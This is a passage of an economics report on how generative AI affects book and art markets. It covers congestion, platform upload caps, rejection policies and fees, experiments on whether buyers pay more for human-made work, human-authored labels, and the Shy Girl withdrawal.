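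Looking only at established authors, or at the artists in the Pixiv study, also leaves out anyone who would have started writing or drawing in 2024 but decided it was no longer worth it.

### Artists' jobs and pay

So far, official US employment data show little damage. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) used 2017 to 2024 data from a survey of employers and a census survey of individuals to compare artistic occupations in which language models could help with many tasks to those in which they could help with few. Through 2023, earnings in the more exposed occupations did about as well as in the others, or slightly better. Employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations in 2023, but only in some versions of the analysis.

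These results don't contradict the studies of platforms, because they mostly describe different people. The employer survey covers payroll staff, such as a designer at an advertising agency, and leaves out the self-employed. The census survey includes self-employed artists but classifies people by their main job, so an accountant who stops selling stock photographs at weekends is recorded as an accountant before and after. Makridis also measured exposure to language models, which may miss most of the threat that image generators pose to illustrators.

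The earnings results cover only about a year after ChatGPT came out, and employers can take years to change salaries and staffing. Makridis found that artists used AI mainly to come up with ideas and support their creative work. That could change their jobs a good deal before it affected their pay, and Makridis does not rule out larger effects as AI use deepens.

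## How readers find work, and how platforms limit uploads

Human creators need buyers to find their work. Economists call the time and effort buyers spend looking a search cost. Listing a book on Amazon is free, even if the extra listing makes shoppers' searches longer. If 10,000 shoppers each spend one second scrolling past it, they lose nearly three hours in total. Other authors can also lose sales if some of those shoppers give up before reaching a book they would have liked. Economists call this congestion, by analogy with a driver who joins a busy road and slows everyone else down without paying for their lost time.

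### When a bigger catalogue makes a good match less likely

Suppose a shop sells 1,000 thrillers, and a particular reader would enjoy 50 of them. The reader looks at 20, chosen at random, and then gives up. If g is the share of thrillers that would suit this reader, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − g)^20

Sellers then add 1,000 AI thrillers, of which the reader would enjoy 10:

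| | Thrillers on show | Would suit the reader | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 64% |
| AI thrillers added | 2,000 | 60 (3%) | 46% |
| AI thrillers added, 1,000 unsuitable ones hidden | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 71% |

After the AI thrillers arrive, the reader has more good thrillers available but is less likely to find one. The reader would have to look at 34 thrillers instead of 20 to get back to a 64 percent chance. However, if the shop's software can hide 1,000 of the unsuitable ones, the reader is better off than before AI.

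Shoppers start with the results the shop puts first rather than choosing at random, so a book on page 400 has almost no effect on them. The harm from a flood of books therefore depends on how many of them the shop shows near the top of its results.

### A model with congestion built in

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, add congestion to a model of a whole creative market. A buyer's gain from a work is

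U = θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD_A)

q is the work's quality, θ is how much the buyer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term, the congestion penalty, grows with D_A, the amount of AI content on the market, and with β, which measures how much the clutter bothers people. η only sets the scale.

The penalty affects buyers like a price increase, but it brings sellers no revenue. Suppose θ is spread evenly from $0 to $10 and every book has a quality of 1. At a price of $4, the 60 percent of people with θ above 4 buy. If AI competition cuts the price to $3 but adds a penalty of $2, only the 50 percent with θ above 5 buy, and each of them is $1 worse off than before despite the lower price.

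Creators in the model choose between working by hand and using AI. Handmade work improves with skill, but better work costs more to make. AI work is cheap, but its quality can't exceed a fixed limit. An illustrator whose best work is only slightly better than AI's can't charge enough more to cover the extra cost of working by hand, so they switch to AI or leave. The result is a gap just above AI's quality limit, which Zhang and Zhang call the "middle-class hollow".

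Their main result is that if β is high enough, cheaper AI makes society worse off even though prices fall. This follows almost directly from their decision to assume the penalty instead of deriving it from how people search, since a large enough penalty will outweigh any benefit. In their simulations, total welfare rises steadily with AI content when β is 0.5 and falls sharply when β is 2.5 or more. They chose a baseline β of 2.0 because it makes welfare rise and then fall, and they had no measurements of real shoppers to base it on.

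In the model, only AI works cause congestion, so a million bad human-written novels would cause none. The congestion penalty is also the same for every buyer, including a fan who searches for a favourite author by name and never sees the clutter.

Zhang and Zhang also simulated the change over time, with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. Almost all the human creators left, and then their number recovered to about 18 percent of the original. Zhang and Zhang used a search program to find settings under which some but not all of the humans remained, so the result isn't a forecast.

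Their comparison of the market before and after AI is more favourable. Total welfare more than triples, and the share of consumers buying human work falls only from 14.4 to 12.8 percent. They report that the average price falls by 72.3 percent, but the average calculated from their own prices and market shares falls by about 42 percent, from 2.32 to 1.34.

Sales on the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied rose 82 percent after AI images arrived, so the clutter can't have driven away more buyers than the extra choice and cheaper production brought in. But buyers can judge a picture at a glance and need hours to judge a novel, so the penalty β is probably higher for books.

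Zhang and Zhang's remedy is a tax on each AI work equal to the harm it does to everyone else:

tax = βη / (1 + ηD_A)

The penalty levels off as AI content grows, so the tax per work falls. With β at 2 and η at 1, the tax is 1 when D_A is 1 and 0.5 when D_A is 3. A falling tax would be right if the millionth AI book did less harm than the thousandth, which is another of the model's assumptions.

### What rankings and recommendations favour

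Sales rankings favour books that are already selling. A high rank brings in shoppers, whose purchases keep the rank high. An author with 5,000 newsletter subscribers can start this cycle on launch day, but a beginner usually can't. Rankings also keep most bad AI books out of sight, because those books sell nothing.

They work much less well for new books, which have no sales history. Nearly all AI books are new, so beginners probably face the most competition from them for shoppers' attention. If Amazon gave new releases the same total exposure as in 2022, the rise from 107,000 to over 300,000 releases a month would leave each one with about a third as much on average.

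Chakrabarty and colleagues provide some evidence on how long books stay visible by tracking the share of human-written novels in their sample that stayed in their genre's top 25 from one quarter to the next. The share fell to about 28 percent, then recovered unevenly to about 62 percent. AI novels were taking more of the top places during the recovery, so they are unlikely to be the main reason for the earlier fall. The sample was also growing fast at the start, which would have pushed books off the lists anyway.

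Lists of related titles can help a little-known author by putting their book next to a famous one. Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that a lesser-known author's book might no longer appear in them, because so many AI books match the same keywords. This is plausible, but he gave no figures. Lists based on keywords should be easier to flood than lists based on what people bought together, because anyone can copy a rival's keywords, but it is hard to get real customers to buy both books.

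### Why star ratings are a weak filter

Star ratings help shoppers only after enough other people have taken a chance on the book. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data, AI books scored about 0.2 stars lower than human-written ones on average. If readers' ratings of a book typically differ by about one star, the margin of error on its average score is about

2 / √n

where n is the number of ratings. With 25 ratings the margin is 0.4 stars, twice the gap between AI and human-written books. It takes about 100 ratings to bring the margin down to 0.2. Just over half the books in their sample had no ratings at all, so for most new books the stars can't help a shopper tell a good one from a bad one.

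This favours older books, which have had years to collect ratings, and established authors, whose fans post ratings quickly. It also rewards sellers who pay for fake reviews, since a new book needs only a few reviews to stand out from those with none.

### Who can afford to advertise

Authors can buy their way past the rankings. Amazon sells sponsored places in its search results by auction and charges for each click. The most an author can bid without losing money is

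maximum bid = earnings per sale × share of clicks that lead to a sale

A novel priced at $4.99 earns its author about $3.49. If one ad click in ten leads to a sale, the author can pay up to 35 cents a click. If the novel is the first of five at the same price, and half the readers of each book go on to the next, a new reader is worth about $6.76 and the author can bid up to 68 cents.

Advertising therefore favours long series, which used to take years to write and which AI makes much cheaper to produce. It loses money on books that people click on but don't buy, so a seller with a hundred poor AI books can't profitably advertise most of them. More bidders would raise the price of a click for every advertiser.

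Chakrabarty and colleagues don't subtract advertising costs from their revenue figures. If authors now spend more on advertising to make the same number of sales, their incomes have fallen by more than those figures suggest.

### Upload caps

Amazon limits how many new books each publisher can add through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), its self-publishing service. In September 2023 KDP lowered the limit to three a day "to help protect against abuse", Publishers Weekly reported. KDP said it hadn't seen a spike in publishing and expected the change to affect very few people, who could ask for an exception. It later confirmed the three-a-day limit to the Authors Guild.

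According to Holloway, the limit fell to ten titles a week in 2025 and to two per format a week on 21 September 2026. However, a week before the latest cut, Rogelberg still gave the limit as three a day. An author can now release two books a week, each as an ebook, a paperback and a hardback. The limit covers only new titles and resets every Sunday.

Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compares 94 archived copies of Amazon's AI disclosure rule with the current one and finds the same wording throughout, although some authors thought Amazon, too, had tightened its AI rules.

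The best-known high-volume author is Coral Hart, who released about 200 AI-written romances in a year, or nearly four a week:

| KDP limit | Most books in a year | Time needed for 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Three a day | 1,095 | 10 weeks |
| Ten a week | 520 | 20 weeks |
| Two per format a week | 104 | 100 weeks |

Only the newest limit would have slowed her down, and only if it applies to the whole account. Amazon's announcement refers to "your weekly limit", which suggests it does. If each pen name had its own limit, she would have needed fewer than ten books under each of her 21 names, far below any of these caps. Even with a limit per account, a second account would have been enough to get around it.

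The cap has even less effect on the other prolific authors in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study. The busiest published dozens of books a year, which is within the limit of 104. The highest-grossing author had only eight AI novels, so the cap would not have affected them.

Amazon's cap of two books a week per account can't do much to limit the total number of books. About 30,000 accounts uploading at that rate could have produced all 3.08 million new ebooks that Amazon listed in 2025. New releases rose by two thirds that year, even though Amazon lowered its upload limit partway through. The cap of two may work better than the earlier limits, but it has been in force for less than three months.

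The upload limit affects some people who have done nothing wrong. For example, an author who moves 30 old novels to KDP from another publisher now needs 15 weeks to upload them.

Since 14 May 2026, Barnes & Noble Press has allowed each account at most 100 titles on sale, according to its *Title Limit for B&N Press Accounts*. Print and digital editions of the same book count as one title, and publishers can ask for a higher limit. Someone with 100 books has to withdraw one to add another, so they have a reason to drop those that don't sell. Under a weekly cap on new books, a bad book can stay on sale indefinitely without reducing how many others the publisher can add. Kobo Writing Life, the self-publishing service of the ebook company Rakuten Kobo, has no fixed limit but may review accounts with over 500 titles.

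### Refusing books

Kobo relies more on rejecting books. Its chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, wrote that in 2025 "we rejected 45% of the self-published books that were submitted", or hundreds of thousands. He said most were rejected because, "best we could tell, the books were generated with AI". Indie Author Magazine's *Booksellers Combatting AI Spam Are Keeping Authors in Mind* quotes both statements from his article in the trade journal Publishing Perspectives.

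Tamblyn attributes more than 80 percent of the rejections to AI, according to The Next Web's *Kobo rejected 45% of self-published books last year, mostly over AI* (2026). That is at least 36 percent of all submissions (0.45 × 0.80). This figure doesn't measure how many submissions contained AI text, because Kobo doesn't try to catch every such book. A rejected book may also count more than once if the seller resubmits it.

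Tamblyn told CBC News that suspected AI had "barely been a factor" in earlier years, according to an interview quoted by e-reader forum member ownedbycats (2026). One book that arrived contained 10,000 apple pie recipes from around the internet.

Kobo Writing Life's *Why was my Book Rejected or Blocked* lists "wholly or partially AI generated" among common reasons for rejection, along with bad translation and too high a price. Read literally, this would rule out many books that Kobo accepts. Tamblyn has said that a ban on all AI use would probably exclude books that deserve readers. He also found that the AI detectors Kobo tried too often flagged human writing and missed AI writing, so in practice the company rejects books that look poorly made and mass-produced, whether or not it can prove how the seller made them.

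This avoids relying on a detector but leaves more to the judgement of whoever checks the book. Kobo hasn't said how many genuine books it has turned away. If 600 of every 1,000 submissions were human-written and Kobo mistook one in 50 of those for AI, 12 of the 360 books rejected as AI would be genuine, or one in 30. Since the total is in the hundreds of thousands, even this low error rate would mean that several thousand authors had a genuine book refused.

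The human-written book most likely to fail a quick quality check is probably a first novel with clumsy prose and a home-made cover. The Kindle years showed that publishers often couldn't tell which manuscripts readers would like, and a quick check could repeat some of their mistakes. But an author whom Kobo rejects can still publish on Amazon, while a writer whom every publisher rejected in 2006 had few other options. AI sellers can also go elsewhere, so when one shop refuses their books, some of those books may appear in another.

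### Charging a fee

Draft2Digital, which distributes self-published books to many shops, has rejected over 70 percent of the titles it received in some months. Its chief executive, Kris Austin, explained why in a webinar described in ALLi's *What the Draft2Digital Fee Changes Mean for You in 2026* (2026). Fraudsters were opening hundreds of accounts with stolen identities and publishing only one or two books on each. Because they had thousands of books, they needed to sell only a couple of copies of each.

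Upload caps can't stop someone from spreading books across many accounts, because each account stays far below the limit. Draft2Digital instead began charging new accounts $20, a fee Austin (2026) announced in April in *Understanding D2D's Activation and Maintenance Fees*. Opening a hundred accounts therefore costs $2,000. An account with two books that each sell two copies, earning $2 per copy, brings in $8 and now loses $12.

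The fee is a much weaker deterrent to someone who puts everything on a single account, where 100 books work out at 20 cents each. Fees and caps therefore work best together, because the cap forces a large producer to open more accounts and pay a fee for each. Draft2Digital considered charging for each book, which would have been closer to the tax in Zhang and Zhang's model, but decided against it.

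A small fee mainly deters books that cost very little to make. If a chatbot novel costs $5 to produce, a $20 fee makes it five times as expensive. The same fee would hardly affect whether a novelist publishes a book that took six months to write. Charging a fee also has an advantage over rejecting books for poor quality, because nobody has to judge the book or work out who wrote it.

The annual fee is harder on human authors. Accounts that earn less than $100 a year now pay $12, so an author who earns $30 a year from a family history loses 40 percent of that income.

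After two months, Austin reported far fewer scam accounts and only slightly fewer new accounts from genuine authors. He said support staff who had been days behind were answering within hours. He gave no exact figures, and he was defending his own unpopular decision at an event run by the Alliance of Independent Authors, a Draft2Digital partner. He expects other platforms to start charging too.

In April, Barnes & Noble also set a minimum price of $14.99 for new printed books (Barnes & Noble Press, 2026). This rules out short, cheap paperbacks whether a person or AI wrote them, so a poet can't sell a new 60-page collection there for less.

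### Closing accounts

Amazon's harshest measure is to close an author's account. Amazon then removes all the author's books and may withhold unpaid royalties. Umstattd (2026), in *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors*, believes Amazon is closing more accounts than ever, including those of many authors who broke no rules. He blames automated checks that misread a book's details. He also blames rivals, who can generate fake page reads on an author's books so that Amazon suspects the author of fraud.

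Umstattd interviewed Lesley Hensell, a consultant who helps people recover Amazon accounts. She described fraudsters who publish a copy or a shortened version of someone's book, build up sales and then accuse the real author of copying. Both advise authors to register their copyright, because a dated certificate helps prove who wrote the book first. Neither gave any figures, and Hensell sees only people whose accounts are in trouble, so the interview is evidence that wrongful account closures happen but not of how common they are.

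Closing accounts is a poor way to deter the kind of fraud that Draft2Digital described. Someone with 100 accounts loses about 1 percent of their income when one is closed, whereas a novelist with a single account loses everything they earn on Amazon. Mistakenly refusing a book is much less serious, since it blocks only that book.

### Keeping AI work apart

Platforms can also accept AI work but keep it away from people who aren't looking for it. Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and now lets listeners filter them out. A bookshop could give AI books their own section. Amazon already asks authors to disclose AI-generated text, so it could use those disclosures to create one, but the section would miss any book whose author lied. Both a separate section and labels would give sellers more reason to lie if they expect to lose readers by disclosing, so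 Amazon would need a detector to catch them.

AI-written submissions became a problem for fiction magazines early on. *Clarkesworld*, an American science-fiction magazine, closed to submissions in February 2023 after a surge of AI-written stories, and reopened the next month. Magazines are more exposed than bookshops because an editor has to consider every story before buying a few, whereas Amazon can list a bad book and leave readers to ignore it. Closing submissions also shuts out every human writer, so it can only be a temporary solution.

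### What the platforms stand to gain or lose

Amazon takes a share of every sale, so it gains when people buy AI books in addition to their usual ones, but not when an AI book replaces a human-written one at the same price. Extra sales of cheap books also bring in little compared with a loyal customer. On ebooks that pay authors the 70 percent royalty, Amazon keeps about 90 cents of a $2.99 sale and about $30 a year from someone who spends $100 a year. If one such reader loses trust in the store and stops buying, Amazon needs about 33 extra sales a year to replace the lost income.

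This gives Amazon good reason to remove misleading books but little reason to act against AI novels that readers enjoy, even if those novels take sales from human authors. An Amazon spokesperson told Rogelberg that the company works to detect and remove books that break its guidelines, "whether AI-generated or not".

Holloway reports in *Kobo CEO Reveals 45% of Self-Published Submissions Rejected for Suspected AI Content* that Tamblyn, Kobo's CEO, describes a choice between putting readers first and putting the "book community" first. Kobo chose the community, which means refusing some AI books that readers might want. James Daunt, who runs Barnes & Noble, has a no-AI policy but might change it if customers want AI books.

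Kobo's choice is partly self-interested. Tamblyn told Il Sole 24 Ore that if automation makes writing unprofitable, "the industry destroys the very product it is supposed to sell". But Kobo alone loses the money when it turns down a sale, while every shop benefits if novelists keep writing. By this reasoning, Amazon should be the strictest, because it has over two thirds of the ebook market and would get most of the benefit.

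But Amazon also sells advertising. When shoppers have trouble finding good books, authors are willing to pay more for a sponsored place, so the authors harmed by congestion make up some of the money Amazon loses to it.

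## Whether buyers pay more for human-made work

A large supply of AI work would affect novelists and illustrators less if enough buyers paid extra for work by people. The human premium is the extra amount buyers will pay for a work because they believe a person made it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses the term for higher ratings, which don't always come with higher prices.

People may pay more for a human-written novel because it is better, because they like its author or the effort that went into it, or because they want something scarce. Only the last two reasons count toward a premium for human work, because a better novel would sell for more even if nobody knew who wrote it. Scarcity applies more easily to an oil painting than to an ebook, since anyone can buy another copy of the ebook. But human-written books as a group could gain status if they became rare.

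For a buyer who knows which work is which:

price gap = difference in quality + human premium

Suppose a reader would pay $5 for a human-written novel and $4 for an AI-generated one without knowing which is which. After finding out, the reader would pay $6 and $4. Of the $2 gap, $1 is quality and $1 is the human premium. Researchers can measure the quality difference by hiding who made each work, and the premium by changing the label on the same work.

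### The market for lemons

Authors gain little from a human premium if buyers can't tell which books are human-written. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of problem in his 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. Sellers know whether their cars are lemons (American slang for bad cars), but buyers don't.

Suppose readers value a human-written novel at $8 and an AI novel at $3, and human authors need at least $6 a copy to make writing worthwhile. Readers who can't tell the two apart will pay at most the average value of a novel:

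price = 8h + 3(1 − h)

where h is the share of novels that are human-written.

| AI share | Most that readers will pay | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $8 | Keep writing |
| 20% | $7 | Keep writing |
| 40% | $6 | Only just keep writing |
| 60% | $5 | Stop |

Once the AI share passes 40 percent, human authors start to leave. Each departure raises the AI share and lowers the price further, until only AI novels are left, selling for $3. Readers would still pay $8 for a human-written novel, and authors would write one for $6, but they have no way to find each other.

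### Which conditions hold on Amazon

Buyers on Amazon mostly can't see whether a person or AI wrote a book. None of the 14,419 novels in the market study by Chakrabarty and colleagues disclosed whether they contained AI text, and Amazon doesn't show buyers what authors tell it about their use of AI. Authors usually know how they wrote their books, so sellers know more than buyers, as Akerlof's argument requires. Novels with substantial AI text cost only about 8 percent less than those with none, so the two kinds have close to a single price, as in the example.

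Readers can still get some idea of a book's quality before buying it, from free previews, reviews and their experience of the author's earlier books. Novels with substantial AI text sell about half as many copies as human-written ones, which would be unlikely if readers chose at random.

Unlike a car owner, who can refuse a low price and keep driving the car, an author gains nothing by withdrawing a finished ebook. Low prices can only discourage authors from writing more books, so a collapse in the supply of human-written ebooks would take years. People published slightly more of them in 2025 than in 2022, so there is no sign of a collapse so far.

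An AI novel is a lemon only to readers who would have valued it less if they had known more about it. Someone who enjoys it and doesn't care who wrote it got what they paid for. So how well the lemons argument fits books depends on how much better human writing is and how much readers care whether a person wrote it.

### Blind comparisons of AI and human writing

Some readers prefer AI prose when they don't know AI wrote it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI with writers trained in top US creative writing programmes. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of an acclaimed author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The readers were 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. They chose between one human and one AI passage at a time.

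The researchers first gave three AI models the same instructions as the human writers. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

They report their results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. For the quality of fine-tuned AI writing, the public's odds ratio was 5.42, which sounds as if readers chose AI more than five times as often. But this figure divides the odds of choosing AI by the odds of choosing the human, so it counts the preference twice. The public chose AI about 70 percent of the time, and (0.70 / 0.30) / (0.30 / 0.70) = 5.4. The share choosing AI is

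√OR / (1 + √OR)

where OR is the odds ratio. Converted in this way, the results are:

| Share choosing AI | AI with instructions only | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Quality, public | 57% | 70% |
| Match to the author's style, trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Match to the author's style, public | 51% | 80% |

Trained writers clearly preferred human work until the researchers fine-tuned the AI. The public slightly preferred AI writing from the start, at 57 percent, but its members barely agreed with each other about quality. Readers also can't judge from a 450-word passage whether a plot holds together for 300 pages. The models dated from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

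Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. This was about 0.3 percent of what the human writers would have charged for a manuscript of that length, which implies a fee of around $27,000. The $81 excludes the work of turning raw AI text into a coherent novel, which could easily cost more than the AI.

### The same text under different labels

Readers tend to rate the same text a little lower when it is labeled as written by AI. In 16 experiments with 27,491 people for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans found that ratings of creative writing fell even when the label said AI had only helped. The average fall was 6.2 percent, according to the University of Michigan's business school.

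A small study can easily miss a 6 percent penalty. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people each read one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Readers rated the stories 4.72 out of 7 on average when the label named a human author and 4.52 when it named Claude. That is about 4 percent lower, but the margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 points, too large to distinguish a 6 percent penalty from none. Stories with no label scored lowest, at 4.37.

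The labels had a much larger effect on how much work people thought had gone into the story. On average, people estimated that the human had spent 148 minutes on it and the AI 6 minutes. People who thought a story had taken longer also enjoyed it more. This may be because readers value effort, or because people who like a story assume that someone worked hard on it.

Labels can also change which of two texts people choose. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one short anecdote in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions and asked 556 people which passage fitted each style better:

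| Labels | Share choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

The 13.7-point difference between correct and swapped labels comes entirely from what people believed about who wrote the passages. But the human label also named Queneau, so some of the effect may be respect for a famous author. Haverals and Martin later tried plainer labels, but only on AI models, which were more biased against AI writing than people were. Another limitation is that the question was about style, and someone can think a passage fits a style better without wanting to pay for it.

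### What people pay with their own money

Real payments are a better test, and they show little sign that people pay more for human work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, told 654 Americans either that a short story was by the author Jason Brown or that ChatGPT had written it in his style. GPT-4 had written it in both cases. They stopped the story halfway and asked people how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it.

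To get honest answers, the researchers used a standard method. Each participant names the highest price they would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the named price, the participant pays the drawn price and gets the ending. The named price doesn't affect the draw, so participants can't get a bargain by naming a low one.

Readers who thought ChatGPT wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than the other group did. But the amounts the two groups would pay differed by only 0.2 cents, or 1.1 percent, and their typing times by 1.7 percent. These two differences could easily be due to chance.

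There could still be a small premium for human-made work. In the same data, people who rated the story one standard deviation higher would pay 4.8 cents more for the ending. At that rate, a rating drop of 0.28 standard deviations should lower what people would pay by only about 1.3 cents, from an average of about 18. The experiment was probably too small to detect such a difference. Participants had also already read half the story, so the results may not apply to someone deciding whether to start a novel they know is by AI.

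The newest experiment, *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), used current models and a different product, simple computer games. People designed games by telling an AI coding agent what to change, and an AI designed games on its own using the same agent. Other participants then said how much they would pay to play each game for a minute instead of a basic version. The three studies had 1,025 participants in total, including 180 who worked in creative jobs such as game development and graphic design.

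In the first study, people would pay 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for human-designed ones. The AI's games also did better than the professionals' games, although the AI had one attempt at each game and the human designers had three rounds of changes. Players rated the AI's games as more creative, more fun and more polished.

Across the studies, players would pay 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games than for human-designed ones when they didn't know who had designed a game, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The 0.8-cent difference is indistinguishable from zero. Telling some players that their payment would go to the human designer didn't noticeably change what they would pay either.

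The reported p-value of 0.79 implies a margin of error of about 6 cents, so the true premium could still be 6 or 7 cents on a 37-cent game. The human designers also relied on AI to write the code, so the comparison was between AI alone and a person using AI, and it doesn't measure what people would pay for a game made without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also question how far their findings apply to books and music, where a few stars attract much of the demand.

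### What people say and what they buy

Many more people say they would pay extra for human-made work than seem to do so. In *Struggle Premium*, a 2026 survey study, 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, 36.6 percent said they would pay more for the story they had just read if a human had written it. Those readers rated the story half a standard deviation lower if they thought AI had written it, but the label hardly affected what they would actually pay.

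Sales of AI novels grew in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, which shows that such books can sell. But the listings didn't mention AI, so the sales don't show that buyers were indifferent to it.

Stock images are better evidence, because the site that Goldberg and Lam studied labels its AI images and charges the same for them as for human ones. The AI images were nearly as likely to sell, which suggests that most buyers didn't care strongly about human work. But a company that needs a picture of a tennis ball for a brochure has little reason to care who made it, and a reader choosing a memoir may care more.

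People who prefer human work can choose AI work by mistake when its origin is hidden. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which 11,123 people guessed whether each of 50 pictures was human-made and then named their favourite. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.6 percent when others judged the same pictures. Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 percent of favourites were AI-made. When people were grouped by their opinion of AI art, between a third and two fifths of each group chose an AI picture that they believed a person had made.

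The participants probably did prefer human art, but in a shop without labels they would have given some of their money to sellers of AI pictures, mistaking them for human work. They may also have assumed that a picture was human-made because they already liked it.

None of these experiments tests the appeal of owning something scarce. Abel and Johnson note that their participants chose in private, but some buyers may pay extra for human work to show others what they value. Paintings and other objects that people display would test this motive better. Heinrich et al. (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered an experiment for June and July 2026 that auctions artworks and mugs printed with poems, telling only some bidders whether a person or an AI made them.

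### Certificates for human-written books

Authors' organisations are trying to make human work easier to recognise. The Authors Guild lets authors certify that a person wrote the text of their book (Authors Guild, *Human Authored Certification*). The Society of Authors launched a similar scheme in Britain in March 2026. By September, over 1,400 authors had joined and registered more than 2,000 books (Dillon 2026, *Human Authored*). The society hopes to extend the scheme to illustrated works and to authors who aren't members.

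In late November, the Writers' Union of Canada opened the Human Authored label to its almost 3,000 members. The label's rules allow AI only for assistance such as research and outlining, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). The label therefore doesn't guarantee that a book was written without any AI, and a novel whose outline came from a chatbot could apparently still qualify.

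These schemes rely mainly on the author's word. John Degen, who worked on the Canadian scheme, writes in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026) that one of the first questions he received was how the union would verify honest use. He thinks critics focus too much on absolute proof, and he dislikes the trend of running other people's writing through AI detectors. Detectors would also be an unreliable check. In the 2025 comparison of AI and trained writers, Pangram detected 97 percent of the ordinary AI passages but only 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models.

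A label that depends on honesty can still work if lying costs more than it brings in:

gain from a false label < chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught

Suppose an author could earn an extra $500 by falsely labeling a book as human-written, with a 2 percent chance of getting caught. Getting caught would have to cost the author more than $25,000 to deter them. A well-known novelist could lose far more than that in future contracts. Someone with 20 pen names would lose only one of them, plus whatever the label's owner could win in court. The label is therefore most believable on books by established authors, although their readers need it least.

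Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* describes another scheme, which certifies books for publishers as well as authors and is advertised as "a process readers can trust". Margaret Atwood is among its supporters. An outside check should be more convincing than an author's own promise, but it costs more, and authors who earn a few hundred dollars a book might not be able to afford it.

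Austrian publishers have rejected a general "AI-free" sticker as unworkable, reports Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software and so has an interest in how people see such labels. The publishers instead adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use. One likely problem is that a sticker would require the publisher to vouch for everyone who worked on the book, including the translator and the cover designer. A contract gives the publisher a claim against an author who lied, but readers learn nothing from it. Belgian publishers are still considering a no-AI mark.

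There seems to be no published evidence yet that any of these marks raises a book's price or sales. Comparing certified books with others wouldn't show whether the mark made a difference, because authors who join a writers' union and register their books probably sell more than average anyway. A bookshop could test this by showing the mark to a random half of its online customers and comparing what the two halves buy.

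### Disclosure rules

Few of the disclosure rules now in force require anyone to tell shoppers that AI wrote a novel. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required anyone publishing AI-generated text to disclose that AI produced it, if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This doesn't cover a romance novel. It could cover a book about an election, but the rule exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

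The EU also requires disclosure of deepfakes, meaning AI images, audio or video that could pass for real. For clearly artistic or fictional works, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. An AI painting of a dragon on a book cover needs no notice under this rule, because nobody would take it for a photograph.

China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video online since September 2025. In the United States, the Copyright Office asks people registering a work to disclose any substantial AI-generated content, but this doesn't put a notice on the work's sales page.

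### The *Shy Girl* case

Suspicion of AI use can end a book's publication even where no law requires AI labels. In February 2025, Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl*. It had good early reviews and thousands of ratings on the book site Goodreads, according to The Washington Times (2026). Hachette, one of the largest publishers, released it in Britain that autumn and planned a US edition for the following spring.

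For months, readers had complained in Reddit threads and a long YouTube video that the novel *Shy Girl* looked AI-written. In March 2026, the New York Times took evidence of AI use to its publisher, Hachette. The company cancelled the US edition the next day and stopped selling the British one, after an investigation concluded that AI had generated large parts of the book. It appears to be the first commercial novel that a major publisher has withdrawn over evidence of AI use, according to the New York Times report quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*.

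Ballard denies using AI. She said she wrote the whole book herself, and suggested that an associate who then did much of the editing and formatting may have put the text through AI. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* quotes her as saying her name was "ruined for something I didn't even personally do". She declined to give details because she was taking legal action.

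If her account is right, a Human Authored label wouldn't have protected her, because she could have signed the declaration in good faith. Hachette's requirement that authors disclose AI use would have failed for the same reason. An author who hires a freelance editor now has reason to ask for a written promise about AI use.

The case is weak evidence of what readers will pay for. The book had sold only about 1,800 copies in Britain, and the publisher withdrew it, so nobody knows how many people would have bought the US edition despite the accusations. Hachette also had a reputation to protect with authors and booksellers as well as readers, while a self-publisher using a pen name has much less to lose.

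## Does abundance devalue creative labour or move it to selection and quality?

Few buyers seem to pay much extra for a work just because a person made it, so creative incomes depend on what else writers and artists have to sell. Some people think they have little else to sell, because AI supplies nearly the same thing for less. Others think cheap text and pictures raise the value of things AI can't supply, such as a trusted name.

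### The two arguments

The argument for devaluation goes roughly like this:

1. Enough buyers will accept AI work in place of human work.
2. The time and money that people have for books, pictures and music grow slowly.
3. So the average human work earns less.
4. Creators can't make up the loss by producing more or by moving to other work.

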